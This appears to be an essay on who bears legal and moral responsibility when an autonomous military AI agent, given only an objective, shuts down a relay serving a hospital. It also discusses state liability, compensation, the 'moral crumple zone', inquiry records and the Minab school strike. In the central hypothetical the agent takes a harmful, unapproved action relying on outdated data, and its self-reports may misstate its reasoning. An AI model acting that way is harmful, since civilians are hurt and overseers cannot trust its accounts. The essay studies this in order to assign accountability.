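Whether recklessness counts matters more for agents than for most weapons. A colonel who gives an agent only an objective may never be virtually certain of any particular harm, however dangerous the agent is. If recklessness doesn't count, he is safer in court when he knows less about what the agent might do. But soldiers lawfully take risks with civilian lives in almost every battle, and judges who know how a risk turned out may underestimate how reasonable it looked at the time. A fair rule would require clear proof that the colonel knew about the danger and had no good reason to accept it. If he had read the developer's warning about the register, that would be good evidence that he knew.

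People can escape conviction for harm they didn't intend even when no autonomous software is involved. In October 2015, a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges.

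### When the state is responsible

A state can be responsible under international law even if no individual is guilty. The conduct must be attributable to the state and breach one of its international obligations. The conduct of armed forces is attributable to the state even when they exceed their instructions. This rule fits the agent well, because the agent's operators can't excuse the state by saying they never told it to shut down the relay.

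Fault can still matter when a court decides whether the state broke an obligation. If the obligation is to take feasible precautions before an attack, for example, judges must decide whether people took reasonable care. If everyone did, the state might win, and the patient's family would then have no claim on this basis.

Because the hospital is in an allied country, its patients may find it easier to get compensation. NATO's status-of-forces agreement lets people in a host country claim compensation for damage that visiting forces cause on duty. The host country handles the claim, and when the visiting force alone is responsible, its government normally pays 75 per cent. Enemy civilians are usually much less likely to get a state to pay. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would have to compensate victims of autonomous weapons even without proof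 of a crime.

Matthias noticed that societies often use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents for which nobody is to blame. This can pay a family's bills, but it doesn't meet Sparrow's demand that relatives learn who was responsible. In 1988, for example, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The United States later agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability, and the captain was never punished.

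State payments can also make individuals less careful if the money comes from a central budget. A defence ministry could charge the cost to the programme that supplied the agent and require the approving official to review the permission. Neither step would require proof that anyone committed a crime.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is hard to divide, the wrong person may get all of it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

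Elish's evidence includes two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that public accounts focused on human error and paid too little attention to how the automated systems had contributed to it.

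These cases show how a crumple zone can work, but not how often it occurs. The operators and pilots also made real mistakes. Inquiries sometimes clear the people closest to the action, as when US Central Command found that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had not been negligent.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, sees the same danger for people who supervise drone swarms in disasters. His literature review concludes that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation has assigned responsibility to specific roles. He also warns that operators may remain formally responsible after they have lost any practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

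The captain is in that position. Her name is on the order, and her shift is in the log. The developer chose to rely on the register two years earlier, and the official who approved the agent may have changed jobs. If the software had prompted her to confirm the shutdown within ten seconds, she would have seemed much more to blame, even though she would have known no more about the hospital.

To prevent this, the colonel could record, before the agent starts work, who is responsible for the register, the permissions, the tests and the controller's workload. Each person should also have the authority to stop the agent if their part is not in order, because otherwise naming them would only add people to blame.

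### What records would an inquiry need?

Responsibility becomes harder to assign as a system becomes more complex, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. An inquiry needs to reconstruct both the agent's choice and the human decisions that made it possible.

| Record | What it might show in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| The order and the permissions in force | The captain set only an objective, and the colonel had allowed shutdowns without approval |
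| The agent's interpretation | It counted only the command network's own services when it compared the two responses |
| The sources it used, with their dates | It read a four-year-old register entry and never checked the live traffic |
| What the display showed, and when | The captain saw "spare relay shut down" two seconds after the event |
| Approvals, with the evidence each person opened | The official saw the test results but not the warning about the register |
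| The exact software, settings and memory | Investigators can run the same agent again |

Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should keep as much of this record as possible, because an agent's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. How the agent interpreted its order is the hardest part to recover. If the agent wrote down its interpretation before acting, investigators could at least compare that text with what it did.

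They could also run the agent again with one fact changed. Suppose it shuts down the relay in 95 of 100 runs with the original register, but in only 4 of 100 when the register mentions the hospital. The missing entry would then be a major cause of the shutdown, and the inquiry should ask who was supposed to keep the register up to date. If the agent still shuts down the relay in 95 runs with the hospital listed, a correct register would hardly have helped, and the inquiry should look at how the developer ranked the possible responses and why testers missed the problem.

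Wood quotes a draft text from the UN expert group that would require the effects of autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. Longo cautions that such requirements may demonstrate control only on paper. A log could prove that the colonel signed the permission without showing whether anyone had told him about the register.

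### What is known about Minab

No published evidence establishes that AI selected the school in Minab, Iran, that a US strike hit in February 2026. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officials who blame the people who compiled and checked the target list. Later reports also blamed overreliance on AI. Those reports draw on a Bloomberg News account of the Pentagon's investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The accounts may be compatible, since people could have made the original error and then trusted software that repeated it.

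The reported failure in the records resembles the one in the hospital case. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. If this is accurate, an inquiry should look at who was responsible for connecting the two systems as well as who approved the strike.

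More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Livingstone also reports that the Maven system drafted legal justifications for strikes. If investigators find such a justification for Minab, they will need to know whether a lawyer wrote it, checked it or accepted it without checking.

The Pentagon's unreleased report may answer these questions. In October, officials told The Straits Times that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon officially maintained that it was still under way. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon would still decide when the report was complete.
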